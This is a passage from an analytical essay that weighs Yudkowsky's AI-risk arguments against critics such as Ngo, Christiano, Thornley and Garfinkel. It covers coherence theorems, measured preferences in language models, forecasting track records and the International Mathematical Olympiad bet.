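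A group of reactions that no set of values could fit would count against the theory. Wentworth expected a few exceptions, and predicted that biologists who investigated one would find that the cell gained something useful from the extra resources it used, such as a faster response to signals. If they found no benefit, he would call it "a very big strike against expected utility theory". Shimi had worried that explaining exceptions this way let the theory survive any result.

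Such a fallback has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for an unseen planet that could explain why Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory. They tried to explain Mercury's deviations the same way, but the planet they looked for, which they called Vulcan, didn't exist. The fallback is a real test as long as people are willing to eventually give up the search.

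The simplest case is a retrodiction, because biochemists already knew that cells restrain pairs of reactions like the one above. There doesn't seem to be a published test of Wentworth's full version, but biologists have tested a closely related idea. In 2002, Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson reported that *E. coli* living on glycerol grew more slowly than a model of optimal metabolism predicted. After about 700 generations of selection for fast growth, the bacteria reached the predicted rate. This is evidence that strong selection removes waste, and training an AI is also a kind of selection. The result is much weaker evidence about planning, because a bacterium can use its food efficiently without planning.

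### When the abstraction was about something else

Yudkowsky himself once focused on the wrong thing because of a powerful abstraction. For years he stressed recursive self-improvement, but then deep learning brought large gains while people were still designing the systems. At the start of the second dialogue, he told Ngo that DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning had shifted his views a lot. He denied that the abstraction itself had failed. In his view, researchers had reached powerful AI by another route when they found that they could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 chips.

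He compared his mistake to that of a company that worries about how its app will handle a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. The company may have been right about scaling. He called this "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" and thought it taught a different lesson from an incorrect argument.

Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. He said the argument was incorrect with that premise included. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Including the premise can greatly lower confidence in a forecast. Someone who is 90% sure that self-improvement works as described, but only 50% sure that nothing else will matter more, should put 45% on both being true.

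Ngo then argued that Yudkowsky needed the same premise to get from consequentialism to human extinction, and that the chance of another surprise made the premise harder to believe, even if nobody could say what the surprise would be. Yudkowsky found another revolution before AGI quite plausible. But he had already allowed for miracles, and he asked why anyone should expect one in that particular place. He also said he had proposed self-improvement as the way AI would go far beyond human level, not as the way it would reach human level.

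Ngo was right about the premise, but Yudkowsky's last point limits what follows from it. Deep learning didn't refute the narrower claim about what happens after AI reaches human level. It also didn't make the future look safer, since the surprise was that AI advanced faster than Hanson had argued it would. The case is a good reason to be less confident in a forecast based on one abstraction, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong.

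### Do coherence theorems fill the gap?

Yudkowsky expected capable agents to fit expected utility theory mainly because of the coherence theorems. People in AI safety say these theorems show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of them shows this.

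The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing both options with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers. Continuity means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. An agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. The theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

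Thornley asked whether a money pump could force an agent to have complete preferences. Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar. It doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't consider worse than the album, and ends up a dollar poorer than when she started.

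She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proved that this rule protects her from every pump of this kind, without making her act against a preference, if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can plan ahead. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Petersen had formalised a similar rule. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also concludes that agents with incomplete preferences may choose dominated strategies but don't have to.

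In a reply, a commenter who was apparently the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called the claim that there are no coherence theorems "straightforwardly wrong" and proved a small one. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, then its preferences can't form a cycle. The commenter acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and the two eventually agreed on the mathematics. The commenter also held that coherence theorems can't by themselves establish that AI is dangerous, because someone first has to argue that the AI will have goals.

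Even complete preferences wouldn't be enough to show that an AI would be the dangerous planner Yudkowsky expects. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks twitching highest. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* adds a more useful example, a chess program that plays far better than any human but considers only legal moves and has a utility function that covers only the game. The post concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to train and more competitive. Defenders of coherence arguments can exclude the twitching robot by considering only goals about outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by giving the agent values about the state of the world at a final time. But this assumes the agent has such goals, and the dispute was about whether training produces them.

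A more modest claim survives all this. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that there is a pressure towards goals, but not a guarantee of them. If the pressure is strong, AI models should become more coherent as they become more capable, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

### Measuring the preferences of AI models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the evidence most favourable to Yudkowsky. In the study, 23 language models chose between pairs of possible events drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. As models got larger, the value they placed on a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted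 average value of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The results for gambles suggest that the models weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, before anyone had these results. His prediction is a partial success because the models were answering questionnaires and had learned from text by people who already think in terms of better odds and bigger prizes.

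The questionnaire also has a flaw that matters for Thornley's objection, because the models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't report that two options were incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of preference data in general. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but the woman with the egg and the album would also choose if forced to.

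Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test closer to Thornley's extra dollar. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers freeing some political prisoners to building a park, for example, should not switch to the park when the offer is to free all of them. On average, the models' choices matched the full order in only 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

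The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Some dips might also occur because a model picks arbitrarily between things it can't rank. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise warns that variable choices aren't necessarily irrational. The differences between models are harder to explain this way. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, the smallest model scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle model still beat the largest. This is weak evidence that greater capability steadily pushes models towards coherence, though the smaller models may have inherited some of their abilities from larger ones.

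Consequentialism requires preferences that guide what an agent does, as well as consistent answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse when the prize was funding for a harmful cause, so they didn't ignore the offer altogether.

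Other experiments found a closer link between preferences and actions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models made decisions about contracts that could earn or lose money, and roughly maximised expected utility given their own estimates of success. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do. But in the strategic games of *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a special persona favoured their own payoff more than their earlier answers suggested. Expected utility seems to describe these models well within some tasks, but much less well when researchers apply utilities fitted on one task to another.

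A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that his theory is about AGI, and that incoherence in today's models merely shows that AGI hasn't arrived. That reply is consistent, but it rules out today's models as evidence either way, so the disappearance of circular preferences in Mazeika's largest models can't support the theory.

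## What happened when critics asked for forecasts and bets?

Paul Christiano also asked Yudkowsky for predictions, but he wanted numerical ones about future events. Yudkowsky often said that people who expect AI to advance smoothly, including Christiano, get surprised by what happens. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top human Go player in 2016. In November 2021 Christiano argued that if Yudkowsky was right, the two of them had to predict different things, so Yudkowsky should be able to name a question on which he would do better. Christiano offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

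Christiano also listed areas where he expected to win, including scores on AI benchmarks one, two and five years ahead, investment in AI, the cost of large training runs, revenue from self-driving cars, and progress in unrelated technologies such as solar power. He thought Yudkowsky expected measurable trends to break too often. They could test this by picking ten quantities and counting how many would have a year with four times as much change as any year before it. Christiano constantly saw news that seemed to favour Yudkowsky, and more that seemed to count against him, but he wanted to bet in advance because he didn't fully trust his reading of past events, which hindsight might have distorted.

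Yudkowsky didn't pick a topic. He described his own story as business as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, and Christiano's as smooth growth that leads to a smooth end of the world. Both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, so he saw little to bet on. He suggested that Christiano publish his forecast for the next five years and take credit if it turned out right, even if no one had disagreed with it.

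Christiano accepted that they might agree about the near future, but said that if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and point out how much the world looked the way he had described it. Christiano was right, because an event doesn't change the odds between two theories that gave it the same probability. Yudkowsky answered that he had been talking about older gradualists, above all Hanson, and that their surprise at AlphaGo didn't oblige him to know where Christiano would go wrong next. That is a fair answer about Hanson, but it gives no reason to trust Yudkowsky over Christiano.

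The exchange produced a few rough forecasts. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, while Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach their mark first. Yudkowsky said they were still only drawing images of the future, but he thought that was much better than having none. Christiano conceded that betting might not be a good use of their time and that, if so, he had been wrong to claim the epistemic high ground.

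### Predicting the end without the path

In a third dialogue, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any. He said that he couldn't know this sort of thing from his model, apart from "a rare flash of predictability".

An end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A spectator who can't predict the moves in a chess game can still be almost sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction, between easy and hard calls about the future, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the spectator is confident because stronger players have won many earlier games in many different ways. Nobody has observed a series of earlier AGIs, so confidence about AI's end point has to come from the theory that the critics wanted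 to test.

Yudkowsky did make one clear claim about the path in a September 2021 discussion with Christiano. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. They were discussing Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky argued that a technology with nearly all the right parts often has almost none of the effect. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

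A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to settle how surprising DeepMind's Go programs had been. Christiano estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 Elo points a year (Elo is a rating of playing strength based on results). AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in roughly five. After some corrections, he guessed that it was ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before and expected fewer jumps in a large industry, so he considered it weak evidence about AGI. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the measure of progress in hindsight to make things look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014.

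Christiano concluded that he and Yudkowsky both expected AI to look like other technologies for a while, but disagreed about the natural end point. He wished Yudkowsky's view yielded some prediction that could be checked before the end. Yudkowsky felt this was like asking for predictions about global warming at the level of *Homo erectus*. If so, he couldn't expect early confirmation of his view, and neither he nor his critics could test it against the years when AI still looked like other technologies.

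### What counts as a track record?

Yudkowsky still claimed some credit for foresight. He said events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had fit his views better than Hanson's, and that he had recognised the importance of AGI before most effective altruists did. He also praised Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for predicting that deep learning would work, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, for predicting that larger language models would keep improving.

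*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a post by the LessWrong user Jotto, compares this to a market pundit who always warns of trouble and takes credit whenever prices fall. Jotto wanted forecasters to state their predictions in advance, word them unambiguously, give probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions, for changing their minds in predictable directions, but he hadn't published competing forecasts. He had explained elsewhere that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions".

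A month later, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reviewed some of Yudkowsky's older predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement finding a crucial insight and needing little computing power. AI has since needed huge amounts of it. Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

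Ngo defended Yudkowsky in the comments, saying that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions had never made big claims. He thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but by then he was concerned with whether the risk of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%, and being innovative doesn't make someone's probabilities accurate.

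Another commenter complained that Jotto had refused to count Yudkowsky's qualitative successes but then approvingly shared Garfinkel's list of qualitative failures. A track record consisting only of scored forecasts leaves out both Linus Pauling's discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Jotto answered that when people without scored forecasts boast about their foresight, others may reasonably point out what they seem to have got wrong.

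The demand for equal treatment is right, but the result depends on the standard. Under a strict one, most of the 2008 debate can't be scored for either side, because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave dated probabilities for what deep learning went on to do. Yudkowsky's predictions from 1999 and 2001 had dates and failed, though he has disowned his work from before 2003. Under a looser standard, the basement scenario counts against him and his early concern about AGI counts in his favour.

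### The Olympiad bet

Christiano's challenge led to one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, school students try to solve six very hard problems, and about 8% of contestants win gold medals. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024, which Christiano considered about 1% likely. Someone then mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to "at least 16%" without studying the matter further. Christiano first said less than 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking through ten past contests and noticing that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold. He gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

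*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) says Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad earned gold within the contest's time limits. The winner would get credit as a forecaster.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers and that the model kept to the time limit. The year before, DeepMind's systems had taken two to three days to reach the silver standard. Traders on a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had argued over whether a model built after the 2025 contest would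 count, but DeepMind's result made the question irrelevant. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour in December, and according to a commenter on his post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

The gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate (16%) as on Christiano's (8%), which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had trusted them equally would raise Yudkowsky's share of that trust from 50% to 67%, and one who had started at 20% would raise it to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

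Even a factor of two is too large for judging whose theory of AI is right, because the calculation treats each man's number as the output of his worldview, and neither had spent long on his number. One commenter proposed a factor of about 1.05, which would move the first observer from 50% to just over 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence". He still planned to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% if he lost.

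The mix of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six were easy or medium by Olympiad standards, which had happened only one other time since 2000. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem selects that one, so the event he had given a 4% chance didn't happen in 2025, even though he lost the main bet.

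Yudkowsky's 16% was also lower than some other forecasts. One commenter on Christiano's post estimated 30%, and a trader there reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%. The gold medal favours a 40% forecast over Yudkowsky's by 2.5 to 1, a larger ratio than for Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's.

Showing which of the two men forecasts better would take many bets like this. If 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky would gain one bit about one time in six and lose about an eighth of a bit the rest of the time. He would gain an average of only 0.05 bits per bet, so he would need about 20 bets to expect to gain one bit. Christiano had wanted a bigger portfolio of bets for this reason.

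They discussed at least one more possible bet. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to put more than 25% on the world economy growing by over 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. This came close to their real disagreement. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, and they don't seem to have settled the terms.

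### What they said about science

In the third dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky made larger claims about whether AI could do science without general intelligence. Ngo expected AI to become better at research than people in the bottom tenth of intelligence before anyone built AGI. Those people have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack, and their brains work much like Einstein's. Ngo therefore thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI surpassed them but stalled before it reached Einstein's level. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would stall before it reached even their level, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

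Ngo and Yudkowsky couldn't turn it into a test. Ngo suggested giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and then comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks in that way, and that rearranging sentences about economics has little to do with a talent for science. Published papers wouldn't settle it either, because Yudkowsky thought many were empty, and he found that MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated ones. Ngo said this position wasn't unreasonable but made opposing predictions harder to find.

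Yudkowsky was more specific about particular models. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable and correct science papers, and he was right. He said much the same, a little less firmly, about a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture, more layers and more training. That prediction is harder to score because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5 to reason at length, so it wasn't the model he had described. He couldn't rule out that people would find some way to get science out of shallow methods within five years, a period that ends about now. If they did, he would ask whether the system had learned enough shallow patterns to add up to something deep.

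Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected it to need new techniques. Yudkowsky said he had the same sense. He thought mathematics was shallower than science, and would have been astonished if mathematics had proved harder for AI than developing nanotechnology.

AI has since gone far beyond school contests, so mathematics was within its reach, as both men expected. This doesn't show whether AI managed it with shallow thought, because neither man had said how to measure depth. Yudkowsky had listed inventing new ways to represent a question among the marks of deep thought, but he didn't say how to recognise this in a proof. He could say that the models have become deep, and Ngo could say that the work needed less depth than people assumed. Ngo's claim about weak reasoners is hard to settle for a similar reason. AI now does better research in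 mathematics than most people could, but whether this happened before AGI depends on whether today's models already have the general intelligence Yudkowsky meant.

The speed of progress fits Yudkowsky's view somewhat better. He had said that AI was crossing the range from weak to brilliant human performance in less and less time, and DeepMind's systems went from silver-medal to gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in a single year. But he gave no figure for how fast this should happen, so nobody can say how much credit he deserves.

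Rohin Shah, in his conversation with Yudkowsky, expected that the heuristics AI systems learn would deepen gradually. This forecast is also too vague to score, because it gives no rate. The closest available measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But loss can fall quickly without any sudden change in a model's heuristics, so a sharp drop wouldn't refute Shah.

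Christiano's proposed test with ten quantities would have been easier to score, but he and Yudkowsky never chose the quantities. Choosing them now, when people can see which trends broke, would allow the hindsight that Christiano wanted the bets to prevent.
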